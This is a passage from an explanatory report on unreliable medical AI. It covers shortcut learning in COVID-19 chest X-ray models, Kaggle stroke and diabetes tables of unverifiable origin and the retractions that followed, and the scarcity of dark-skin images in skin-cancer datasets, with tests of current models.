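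The final version covers 606 models, none of which detects COVID-19 from X-rays. Tests for the virus had become widely available by then, so the reviewers concentrated on models that predict who will catch the disease or become seriously ill. The 606 include 225 external tests of existing models. Wynants and colleagues rated 545 of the 606 (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 (5%) at low risk. The most common fault was too small a sample, which affected 408 models. A few models performed adequately in sound studies, including QCovid and the ISARIC4C Deterioration model.

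### External validation as a remedy

Testing on outside data exposed the problem in DeGrave's replicas. Such a test works when the shortcut fails on the new data, as a hospital's own style of lettering usually will. The drop in performance does not show which shortcut is responsible, and fixing the model still requires better data.

Testing a model at a second hospital may not reveal a shortcut that also works there. Suppose another hospital takes the front-to-back view of 58% of its COVID-19 patients and 5% of everyone else, as in the Valencia data. A model that looks only at the view would get an AUC of 0.77 there too, and the external test would appear to confirm that the model works. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could recognise both a patient's sex and the view in X-rays from either dataset, so a COVID-19 model could use either clue in a new hospital. They therefore recommend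 examining what a model bases its predictions on as well as testing it elsewhere.

An external test also needs enough patients with COVID-19. Even with 200, the detection rate would still have a margin of error of several percentage points. Testing that many in 2020 would have required reliably labelled COVID-19 images from a separate source, about half as many as the entire GitHub collection held. Only 13 of the 62 papers in Roberts's review reported an external test, and one of those was the test on a merged set that included the training images.

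In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative images, collected with the model's purpose in mind. The hospital an image came from then no longer indicates the diagnosis, provided that the proportion of positive images is similar in each hospital. Clinicians can also warn about differences within a hospital, such as a separate X-ray machine for COVID-19 wards.

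Even with a small dataset, developers can make a model more reliable by first training it on other chest X-rays. Many teams instead started with a model trained on everyday photographs and adapted it to a few hundred COVID-19 images. In experiments by Haynes, models first trained on other chest X-rays lost significantly less performance between datasets and depended less on areas outside the lungs, though neither problem disappeared.

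### Did the emergency justify the haste?

The defence of these projects is that people were dying, tests were scarce and a rough tool might have been better than none. James Rudd, a senior researcher on the Cambridge review, acknowledges that there was "such a hunger for information" early in the pandemic. Nobody could have spent two years collecting images carefully, and sharing them quickly let other researchers start work.

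Publishing near-perfect scores without checking them is much harder to justify. Removing the lungs from the images and testing the model again requires no new patients. DeGrave's team needed about five hours to train each model on one ordinary graphics card, so a few days would have been enough to produce a warning. The resulting flood of papers was also a problem. Driggs, Selby and colleagues write in *Machine learning for COVID-19 diagnosis and prognostication* that researchers produced thousands of models and that even experts had difficulty picking out the useful ones.

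The haste also brought little benefit to patients. Gensheimer (2026), in *Creating strong predictive models in oncology*, counts more than 1,000 papers on detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays and knows of no model that doctors ended up using. He notes that swab tests were accurate and fast, so there was little need for one. That judgment is partly hindsight, since nobody knew in March 2020 how soon tests would be plentiful. One possible exception to the lack of use is COVID-Net, one of the faulty models. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reports evidence that several hospitals installed it, though perhaps only for research. DeGrave thought that clinical use was rare or nonexistent, so the models probably did little direct harm.

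Some of the prognostic models that Wynants and colleagues found adequate were developed during the same emergency, which suggests that speed alone was not the problem. The urgency justified imperfect data and rapid sharing, but it made reliable performance figures more important, because a hospital in a crisis has little time to check them. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a later review, still cites old AUCs of up to 0.95 for COVID-19 imaging as evidence that AI reliably supports doctors.

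### Shortcuts in today's medical foundation models

Shortcuts persist in models that are newer and much larger than the COVID-19 models of 2020, and some of the old images are still in use. *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025) found four COVID-19 collections, including a version of COVIDx, in a large benchmark for medical AI. After checking where the images came from, the researchers removed 2,058 questions, about 2% of the total.

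The most direct evidence comes from *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which presents software that adds one disease to a real, normal chest X-ray and leaves the rest of the image largely unchanged. If a model scores each disease separately, adding a lung tumour should not raise its score for a hernia. All four models tested, including two foundation models, changed their scores for diseases that had not been added. Adding a tumour raised the foundation model Ark+'s scores for other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to have learned that sick people tend to have several conditions at once, which is true on average, but a doctor needs to know which disease a particular patient has.

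The result is somewhat weaker because the editing software often enlarged the heart when it was supposed to make a different change, so part of the rise in enlarged-heart scores was correct. This error cannot easily explain the rise in hernia scores.

Cooke and colleagues then trained a new model on both real and edited X-rays. On the two American collections closest to its training data, its AUC was 3 to 19% higher than that of a model trained only on the real images. On outside collections, its AUC was 1 to 11% higher for five of the six diseases, but models trained on far more real data still did better. Because each edited image contained only one added disease, the new model also tended to underestimate a disease when another was present, the opposite of the earlier fault.

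Other evidence is less direct. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, and a model can learn to recognise the drain, which is inserted only after diagnosis. An older model cited in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) had an AUC of 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on those without. When the researchers tested MedCLIP, which was trained on chest X-rays including a COVID-19 set, the figures were much closer, at 0.84 and 0.81. But MedCLIP's confidence rose late in its processing, a pattern that earlier experiments had linked to small objects, and its probabilities poorly matched how often patients had the disease. Firm conclusions are difficult because some of the labels are wrong. Of five images that the researchers inspected by eye, three were labelled "no drain" but showed one. They also found an X-ray of a skull labelled with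 lung diseases.

Current models also still encode where an image came from. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) examined their embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts an image. A simple classifier given only these embeddings identified which of 15 companies made the X-ray machine 86% of the time, and which of 37 institutions the image came from 47% of the time. The images themselves contain this kind of information, since a model that Rafferty and Rajan trained to tell their four public X-ray collections apart did so almost perfectly.

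However, a model can encode which hospital an image came from without using that information to make a diagnosis. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) shows that the origin of a brain scan can be recovered even from an untrained model, so training a classifier to identify the hospital from a model's embeddings doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. In microscope images of tissue, the medical centre has also been linked to models' mistakes. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested whether embeddings identify the centre. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) reports that all ten models encoded it strongly and that their mistakes followed misleading similarities between images from the same centre. It also cites a later study that extended the test to 20 models and 34 centres.

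General-purpose models can take a different kind of shortcut by using the accompanying text to answer a question about an image. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested GPT-5 on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with and without their images. GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. The images helped, but a high score on such a test is weak evidence of how well a model reads a scan.

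## Stroke and diabetes tables of unknown origin

Nobody has been able to establish that the patients in two popular Kaggle health tables exist. One table is for predicting stroke and the other for predicting diabetes. Each row lists a supposed patient's age, sex, blood glucose, body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) and a few other details, with a label for the disease. The X-rays in the merged COVID-19 collections were real, although the developers who merged them often lost track of where an X-ray came from.

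In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) found 125 peer-reviewed papers that used one or both tables for a clinical prediction model, which estimates a patient's risk of a disease. The papers' first authors worked in 32 countries.

### Why the tables look artificial

*В популярных медицинских наборах данных нашли признаки ненадёжности* (Хусаинов, 2026), an article on a Russian medical news site, describes what the researchers checked. The stroke table has 5,110 rows and 12 columns, and only 0.3% of its roughly 61,000 values are missing, nearly all of them BMI values. Hospital records usually have many more gaps, because doctors don't order every test for every patient and some results get lost. The ages stop at 82, although many people have strokes later than that. The distribution of glucose readings also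 changes abruptly after a certain patient number, as might happen if someone had joined two batches of data.

The diabetes table has exactly 100,000 rows, of which 6,939 are duplicates. Almost 30,000 of the supposed patients have a BMI between 27 and 28, whereas real patients would be spread much more widely. Readings of glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over two to three months, also repeat a small set of values. This repetition may account for some of the duplicates, since rows built from few values will sometimes match, but the repetition itself would still need an explanation.

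Duplicates also make a model look better than it is. If a developer tests a model on a random fifth of the rows and trains it on the rest, an exact copy of a test row has an 80% chance of being in the training data, and the model may have memorized the answer.

These oddities don't prove that anyone invented the data, since an owner might cap ages to protect the privacy of the oldest patients or fill in missing values before sharing a table. In their February 2026 preprint, quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Friday Roundup* (2026), the researchers judged the tables "likely to be simulated or fabricated". In the published abstract, they conclude only that nobody can verify the tables' authenticity. That is reason enough not to use the models in patient care. If the rows came from a simulation, a model trained on them learns the simulation's rules, and a high AUC shows only that it learned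 those rules well.

The labels would be a problem even if the patients were real. The stroke table does not distinguish strokes caused by a clot from those caused by bleeding, which need different treatment, and the diabetes table does not separate type 1 from type 2. The stroke label also records whether a person has had a stroke but not when. A model meant to predict strokes needs measurements taken before the stroke, and users of this table cannot tell whether its measurements were.

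### Nine questions about provenance

TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model. Gibson and colleagues applied nine of its items to the origin of the two tables. The items cover who collected the data, where, when, why and how, which patients they included and how they checked the records. ThePrint's *AI models to predict stroke, diabetes were built on unverifiable data* (2026) also mentions ethics approval and the sampling method. Both tables scored zero out of nine, according to the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026), where three of the four researchers work.

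The stroke table's uploader kept its source confidential and warned that the table was for education, not research. The diabetes table supposedly came from the electronic records of several healthcare providers, but its uploader refused to name them. Хусаинов reports that the 125 papers together gave only about 7% of the provenance information that the checklist requires, or less than one item per paper.

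Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (May 2026) lists several origins that researchers have given for the stroke table, including clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers and health records held by the consulting firm McKinsey. *Predictive modelling and identification of key risk factors for stroke* (Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) describes the table as a McKinsey dataset of people in Bangladesh. It reports that 30% of the original 29,072 records are public. That would be about 8,700 records, but the table has 5,110 rows.

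Sahriar, Mauya and colleagues state in *Unlocking stroke prediction* that they needed no ethical approval because the stroke table is "a well-known secondary dataset". Their note on where to find the data names a diabetes dataset but links to the stroke table.

### From Kaggle to clinics and reviews

Many of the researchers presented their models as ready for patients. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* (2026) reports that 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. Gibson and colleagues found evidence of clinical use for three models. Retraction Watch describes three such accounts: one team planned to use its model at a hospital in Indonesia, another said its model had correctly diagnosed a stroke, and a third was introducing its model at a local heart clinic. These statements by the developers show that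 the models were in or near clinical use, but not how many patients they affected or whether anyone was harmed.

Developers built 11 more models into computer or phone tools. Two of these tools, both stroke-risk calculators, were still online when The Medical Republic published its article. A medical-device patent held by the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California cites another model, though the device may not rely on it. The researchers found no policy documents that cited any of the models.

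The models had spread much further in the literature, where 86 review articles cited them. Adrian Barnett, one of the four researchers, calls this "a kind of laundering effect", because few readers of a review go back to check the data behind each paper. A review can also count the same table several times. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* lists ten papers that used Kaggle data and six that used health records, disease registries or intensive-care databases. Any of the ten that used the same table are not independent evidence, even if their results agree. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review from October 2026, avoids this double counting by recording which papers reuse the same data.

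### Retractions and replies

Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers. Naeem Ramzan, the corresponding author of the 2024 paper that named McKinsey, replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the stroke table, which he argued made it a commonly accepted resource for experiments. This is a reasonable argument, to some extent, for using the table to compare algorithms, since everyone can run them on the same rows. But Ramzan's team wanted to identify risk factors for stroke, which requires data from real patients. If the table is unreliable, the other 25 papers have the same problem.

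*Scientific Reports* retracted the paper on 13 April 2026. The editors write in the *Retraction Note* (Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) that the authors could not provide further information about the data's provenance or accuracy. All five authors disagreed with the decision. On 26 May, the journal retracted another stroke model paper for much the same reason, again over its authors' objections, according to the *Retraction Note* (Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi, 2026). By 10 July, QUT had counted seven retractions, less than 6% of the 125 papers. Elsevier and MDPI, which had published 20 of the papers between them, told Retraction Watch in May that they were investigating.

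Researchers have continued to use the stroke table. It appears in *A multi-modal data fusion and real-time monitoring on stroke risk prediction*, which *PLOS One* published in April 2026, two months after the preprint. In July, another team justified using the table by saying that more than 100 research articles had done so. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026), the team took that figure from Barnett's work criticising the table.

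Kaggle, which belongs to Google, says synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" on its site. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that such datasets are for benchmarking and development and should not be used as primary evidence for medical research or decisions. The distinction is sound, but it only helps users who know which datasets are synthetic. Kaggle relies on uploaders for that information, and the diabetes table's uploader described its rows as real health records. Researchers have less excuse for relying on the stroke table, which carried a warning against research use.

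### Film stars, children and fingerprints

Photographs on Kaggle have caused similar problems. One collection supposedly showed 1,024 different stroke patients with drooping faces. It included Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, George Clooney and Angelina Jolie, often with the same picture repeated. Many other photographs showed people with Bell's palsy, a type of facial paralysis. Doctors have to distinguish it from stroke, and a model that learns to label it as stroke would not help them do so.

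Researchers nevertheless used the collection in a *Scientific Reports* paper on detecting strokes in real time, which the journal retracted on 29 June 2026. Barnett had told Kaggle that the photographs were "scientific nonsense", but the company removed them only after the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association* complained that the collection contained its copyrighted pictures, several of which appeared to show a child.

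Another collection led to many more retractions. *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!*, a polemical blog post by Smut Clyde (2026), recounts that a retired engineer gathered 2,940 photographs of children from the internet in 2019 and labelled half of them autistic. According to *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026), the pictures came from websites related to autism and nobody had verified them. A label could therefore reflect where a photograph appeared rather than a diagnosis. More than 90 papers used the collection, and by December 2025 the publisher Springer Nature had retracted or removed nearly 40 publications. The collection stayed in use after the original was taken down because other people uploaded copies, one of them enlarged to 3,374 images.

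In the newest case, more than a dozen papers since 2023 describe models that predict a person's blood type from a fingerprint with high accuracy. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) reports that the Kaggle datasets used in these papers appear to be copies of one older dataset, which contains no blood types. If so, someone added the blood types later without knowing the real ones.

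Researchers noticed these examples because something looked wrong, so the examples cannot be used to estimate what share of Kaggle's health datasets are unreliable. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 datasets to find out.

### Why researchers use such data

Downloading a table takes minutes, far less time than collecting patient data. Kaggle also gives rankings and badges to people who upload popular datasets, and Barnett says they may put these on their CVs. Many users are also unlikely to notice when a health table looks odd. *From PhysioNet to foundation models*, a history published in August 2026, reports that Kaggle has 28.5 million registered users and that many of the most active participants in one medical competition knew little about the subject.

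Researchers who build models also have reason to aim for an impressive score. In 2023, a team collected 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of 96,986 medical papers. They excluded confidence limits and values rounded to one decimal place, which left about 212,000. These should have formed a smooth curve if researchers had reported whatever they found, but there were too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Published guides call an AUC above 0.7 "acceptable" and one above 0.8 "excellent", although these thresholds have no scientific basis.

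Researchers can pass a threshold by trying several analyses and reporting the best. Suppose a model's true AUC is 0.78 and estimates of it vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.02. A single test then has a 16% chance of giving an AUC above 0.80. With ten independent tests, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.80 is 82%. Repeated analyses of one table are not independent, so the real chance would be lower, but it still rises with each attempt.

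Authors probably cause much of this pattern. Journals that prefer high scores could produce a similar one, but the team also found it in *PLOS One*, which does not select papers for impressive results. The analysis covers medical research in general and does not show that anyone behind the 125 papers selected results in this way, though a free table with no missing patients to follow up makes it easy to keep trying for a higher score.

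### What documentation can repair

A datasheet is a standard document in which a dataset's makers explain why and how they collected it, what it contains and who maintains it. Gibson and colleagues want journals and data repositories to require provenance information. Such a rule would have kept both tables out, and an editor can apply it without statistical training.

Documentation often gets lost when people copy data. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) examined how people share 30 popular datasets, ten of them medical, on sites including Kaggle and Hugging Face. They found duplicates, vague licences and missing information. Copies of medical images often keep only the picture and the disease label. Developers then lack the patient IDs they need to keep training and test data separate, and the hospital and scanner names they need to check for shortcuts. Hugging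 Face provides a documentation template but does not require uploaders to complete it. Of the sites the researchers discuss, only PhysioNet, a medical data archive, consistently collects detailed documentation.

Tables can also change as they circulate. *Enhancing accuracy in brain stroke detection* uses a Kaggle stroke table that has the same columns as the 5,110-row table but only 4,981 rows, and is apparently an edited copy of it.

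A compulsory form still depends on truthful answers, and some researchers have already given contradictory origins for the stroke table, so someone has to check. Felix Ritchie, a data-governance researcher interviewed by Dominy, proposes a register of validated datasets and wants journals to reject papers that use any others. This would be much more reliable than a form, but it needs paid staff. The Manitoba Centre for Health Policy in Canada, for example, employs people full-time to validate new data. Strict rules could also exclude useful open collections. Ritchie's colleague Elizabeth Green gives the example of DermAtlas, an open database of skin conditions that helps doctors diagnose some extremely rare diseases.

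Honestly documenting a dataset's faults may not fix them. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, published in October 2026, states that its researchers cannot tell whether their 1,000 records are real or synthetic. This disclosure helps readers judge the results but does not make the model more reliable. Similarly, Stanford's chest X-ray collection CheXpert has a datasheet, but its labels still come from error-prone software that reads doctors' reports.

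The stroke table would be too small even if its origin were proven. *An effective PO-RSNN and FZCIS based diabetes prediction and stroke analysis* describes a version balanced to 4,861 rows with a stroke and 4,861 without. If the rows without a stroke are the originals, the original table of 5,110 rows has only 249 strokes, and the other 4,612 stroke rows are copies or computer-generated. The paper's test data contain 973 stroke rows, almost four times as many as the original table. Holding back a fifth of the original strokes for testing would provide about 50. A model that found 40 of them would have a detection rate of 80%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 89%.

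## Skin disease images with few examples of dark skin

Hardly any of the images in public skin-cancer collections are known to show dark skin, although the images show real patients and laboratory tests on tissue confirmed more than two-thirds of the cancers. Developers use these collections to train models that distinguish cancers such as melanoma from harmless moles. A model trained on almost no cancers on brown or black skin may miss them, and melanoma is much more likely to kill when doctors find it late.

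Health services have begun to buy such models. According to Civio's *¿Lunar o cáncer?* (2025), an investigation by a Spanish news organisation, the Basque health service was preparing to introduce a program called Quantus Skin after an investment of €1.6 million. Its developers had trained it only on white patients, and it missed one in three melanomas.

### What the Fitzpatrick scale measures

Most researchers describe skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, skin that always burns in the sun, to type VI, skin that almost never does. They usually group types I–II as light skin, III–IV as medium and V–VI as dark. The scale came from work on how mostly white populations respond to sunlight (*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, 2026), and it represents darker skin poorly.

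Fitzpatrick types are also based on how easily skin burns, which is not the same as its colour. Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, note that the types agree poorly with instrument measurements of skin colour and that people assign them inconsistently. Someone labelling a photograph can't ask the patient about sunburn and has to guess from the colour in the image. Lighting and the camera can shift a person's apparent tone by more than one step on the Monk scale, a newer alternative designed to cover the world's skin tones more evenly.

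Random errors in skin type labels usually make the gap in a model's performance between light and dark skin look smaller than it is. If some light-skinned patients are labeled as dark-skinned, the model's better results on them raise the dark-skin group's score.

### Eleven images of dark skin

Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, searched for every public image collection that developers could use for skin-cancer diagnosis. They found 21 open datasets containing 106,950 images. Only 2,236 images (2.1%) came with a Fitzpatrick skin type. Another 200 came from a dataset whose makers stated only that all the patients were type II or III. Of these 2,436 images, ten showed type V skin and one showed type VI.

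The 2,436 images came from just three datasets, so nobody can apply their proportions to the rest. But the other datasets are unlikely to contain many images of dark skin. Fourteen of the 21 datasets named a country of origin. Of those, 11 came entirely from Europe, North America and Oceania, and none came from Africa. Ethnicity was available for 1,585 images, and none showed a patient of African, Afro-Caribbean or South Asian background.

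*Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a review from July 2026, reports that mainstream models still rely heavily on two of these collections: the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive and HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images from Austria and Australia.

### How the gap arises

Where the data's purpose was known, the images came from specialist skin clinics or teaching atlases. To appear in a clinic's records, a patient must live near a specialist and usually needs another doctor to suspect a problem and refer them. Doctors tend to diagnose skin cancer later in patients with dark skin, so some of the cases most needed to train a model may reach the clinic late or not at all.

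The choice of disease narrows the group further. Melanoma is much more common in people with light skin, so a collection of melanomas will mostly show light skin even if the clinic treats everyone equally. Melanoma collections also leave out most of what doctors see in an ordinary clinic, including eczema, scabies and fungal infections.

Skin type goes unrecorded because recording it takes time and sometimes extra approval, and Wen and colleagues found no agreed list of details that a skin dataset should include. Privacy rules can exclude more patients from a dataset, since some publishers leave out images of faces and recognisable tattoos.

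A dataset collected in a diverse area can still contain few examples of dark skin. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,500 cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco, with a mix of ethnicities that matched the local population. Among the roughly 1,480 cases with a known skin type, 63 were type V or VI, or about 4%.

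### How an average hides the errors

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 images, of which 950 show light skin and 50 show dark skin. The model is right for 90% of the light-skin images and 60% of the dark-skin ones:

(950 × 0.90 + 50 × 0.60) / 1,000 = (855 + 30) / 1,000 = 88.5%

A buyer who sees only the 88.5% would not suspect that the model is wrong on 40% of dark-skin images. If the developer raised accuracy on dark skin from 60% to 90%, the overall score would rise by only 1.5 points. That score is uncertain by about two points either way, so even this large improvement could be mistaken for chance.

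Reporting the 60% separately is better, but 50 images are too few to measure it well. A simple 95% interval is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) ≈ 0.14

or 14 points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. Narrowing this to five points either way would take about 370 images of dark skin. At 5% of the total, a developer would have to collect some 7,400 images to get them.

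Some researchers summarise fairness in one number. *DermoGPT* (2026), which presents a skin-diagnosis model, divides the model's accuracy on the worst-served group by its accuracy on the best-served group. The model in the example would score 0.67. A model that was right for only 30% of each group would score a perfect 1, so the developers also report each group's accuracy.

### The Diverse Dermatology Images

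Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, created the first public set of skin images with both varied skin tones and biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. They searched ten years of Stanford's records for Black, Hispanic or Latino patients who had had a biopsy. For each lesion on type V or VI skin, they looked for one on type I or II skin with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age. When they found no exact match, they accepted a similar one.

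The DDI set has 656 images, of which 208 show light skin (49 with cancer), 241 medium skin (74 with cancer) and 207 dark skin (48 with cancer). Because the light and dark skin images are matched, a difference in results between them is unlikely to come from a different mix of diseases.

The team tested three existing models and then fine-tuned two of them, which means training them further on DDI images:

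| Model | AUC in earlier tests | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, fine-tuned | Dark skin, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

DeepDerm did no better than guessing on dark skin. It detected 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. ModelDerm detected 41% of the cancers on light skin and 12% of those on dark skin, or about six of 48.

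Skin tone accounts for only part of the fall from the earlier scores. The HAM10000 model scored 0.20 lower than before on light skin, and another 0.15 lower on dark skin. DDI contains uncommon diseases that were rare or absent in the models' training data. Its images are also ordinary clinic photographs, mostly taken with smartphones, whereas the HAM10000 model was trained on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument.

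Fine-tuning closed the gap between light and dark skin. Training methods designed to make DeepDerm fairer without new images did not reduce it, which suggests that the model lacked suitable examples. But the images for fine-tuning and testing came from the same Stanford collection, so the result does not show that fine-tuning would also close the gap at another hospital. An AUC of 0.77 is also far below the 0.92 that the HAM10000 model had achieved on its own data.

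### When experts' labels are worse on dark skin

Many developers have dermatologists label photographs by eye instead of using biopsies. Daneshjou and colleagues asked three dermatologists to label the DDI images this way, and their majority verdict identified 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. For common diseases alone, the figures were 93% and 62%. Adding more images of dark skin labeled by eye would reduce the sampling bias but introduce label bias.

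Labels for individual signs of disease have a similar problem. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, where it often looks violet or dusky. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined SkinCon, a dataset in which experts marked the visible signs in 3,230 images. Within the same disease, the odds that the experts marked redness on dark skin were 0.17 times the odds on light skin. If they marked redness in 60% of the light-skin images of a disease, this ratio implies that they marked it in about 20% of the dark-skin images. Marks for bumps and scaling, which do not depend on colour, showed no clear difference between dark and light skin.

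A model trained on these labels reproduced the pattern on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25. Three software methods for finding wrong labels were worse at spotting possible missed redness than a rule that used only the disease, not the image. Two of the methods look for disagreement between model and label, which tends to miss mistakes the model has learned, as with the driving data.

Li and colleagues could not prove that the redness was real. They compared the labels with captions that other dermatologists had checked, but they had only 109 usable images, and those dermatologists had also worked from photographs. Biopsies would not settle this either, because a biopsy identifies the disease, not how red the skin looked.

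### Tests of current models

The models that Daneshjou's team tested are now old, but newer, more general models show similar gaps. In February and March 2026, Bhagwat and colleagues gave all 656 DDI images to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked for the three most likely diagnoses. The correct diagnosis scored 3 points if listed first, 2 if second, 1 if third and 0 if missing.

| Average score on cancers | Light skin (49) | Medium skin (74) | Dark skin (48) |
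|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.65 |

Gemini did much better than ChatGPT on light and medium skin, but no better on dark skin. A hospital choosing between them by overall score would pick Gemini, but its patients with dark skin would get no better cancer diagnosis than with ChatGPT. On harmless lesions, ChatGPT did no worse on dark skin than on light skin.

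Telling the models the patient's skin type did not significantly improve their diagnoses. In a small exploratory test, giving ChatGPT a badly wrong skin type made it omit ten cancers that it had previously named and name only two that it had previously missed. Both models also raised many false alarms. Gemini listed some form of cancer for 77% of the harmless lesions.

Other recent tests have mostly had similar results. Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, tested ChatGPT-4o on 324 biopsy-confirmed images and found it significantly less accurate at recognising melanoma on types III–VI than on types I–II. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025) reports differences of 0.10 to 0.15 between the lightest and darkest skin for SkinGPT-4, a model built for dermatology.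 *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pools earlier studies, reports an average AUC loss of 0.07 on darker skin.

### Skin tone or unfamiliar diseases?

Some researchers think the field has blamed skin tone for errors that come mostly from differences in disease. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including one they had trained on cancer images. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for each type of disease so that common diseases don't dominate the score. The cancer model fell from 0.62 on familiar images to 0.21 on a collection made up mostly of rashes, infections and other conditions it had not learned. On DDI, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was only 0.10 to 0.18 across the four models. The worst group was the lightest for one model and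 the darkest for another.

The evidence about disease is strong, but the skin-tone comparison is weak. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and the gap between the best and worst groups' scores can never be negative. If a model's true accuracy were 60% for every group, on both cancers and harmless lesions, chance would still produce an average gap of about 0.12 with groups of this size. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a moderate effect of skin tone from none. Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge that it has too few images to support firm claims about direction.

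Rikhye and colleagues, most of them at Google, also found that their model's errors depended on the type of disease and not on demographic factors. But they had 63 cases of skin type V or VI, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so they could have missed a substantial gap between skin types.

Training data often has too few images of both a patient's skin colour and their disease. A model may give a wrong answer for someone with dark skin and eczema because it was trained on few images of dark skin, few of eczema, or both. Adding images of melanoma on dark skin or eczema on white skin would not teach the model what eczema looks like on dark skin.

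### Collecting the missing images

The Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN) covers more skin types and more everyday diseases than most public collections, which shows that deliberate collection can broaden a dataset. According to *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026), its organisers recruited people through advertisements beside web searches rather than through specialist clinics. Between March and November 2023, contributors submitted 5,033 cases, each with one to three of their own photographs.

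SCIN also has new weaknesses. Only about half of the contributors gave demographic details. Up to three dermatologists labelled each case from the photographs, without a biopsy, and they often disagreed. On 78 cases, many of them difficult, one dermatologist's first-choice diagnosis matched the combined first choice of two colleagues only 29% of the time. SCIN can help with rashes, but it supplies few images of confirmed cancers on dark skin.

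Researchers may also test models on a diverse dataset without checking each group separately. Dolphin and Knowles tested three general-purpose models on those 78 cases but gave no results by skin tone. About 18 of the contributors had reported type V or VI skin, which would have been too few for a useful comparison.

Better documentation would at least make such gaps visible. Two of Wen's co-authors, Xiaoxuan Liu and Alastair Denniston, later led STANDING Together, an international project that published recommendations for health datasets in December 2024. It asks publishers to state who is in a dataset, who is missing and how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity. It also asks developers to identify the groups their model might harm and report its performance for those groups. The recommendations are voluntary and set no minimum number of images, so a publisher could follow them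 and still release a dataset with only one patient with type VI skin.

Building DDI required nothing new from patients, since Stanford already had their biopsies and photographs, but it took a lot of specialists' time. Dermatologists checked skin types, diagnoses and photo quality, and four of them reviewed the images for anything that might identify a patient. Ten years of records produced 207 usable images of type V or VI skin.

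Recruiting new patients puts more of the burden on those with dark skin. If they make up 5% of a clinic's patients and a developer wants equal numbers of light-skin and dark-skin images, each of them is 19 times as likely to get a request as a light-skinned patient. People in a small group are also easier to recognise from a photograph and a few personal details. Only seven of the 21 datasets in Wen's review reported patients' consent. Fair collection would need clear consent and probably payment, and the people who contribute should benefit from the resulting model.

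A shortage of images of particular diseases can be easier to fix. Rikhye and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their model with extra examples of rarer conditions. The share of cases in which the model's top three suggestions included the right diagnosis rose from 74% to 86% for photographs taken by clinicians and from 71% to 84% for those taken by patients.

### Whether synthetic images help

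Developers can also train an image generator on real photographs and use it to produce more images of underrepresented groups. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* describes experiments in which the researchers skewed a skin dataset by sex, age or skin tone to see which training methods worked best despite the imbalance. With a generator that can produce images for a chosen skin tone, they can add images to the group that has too few.

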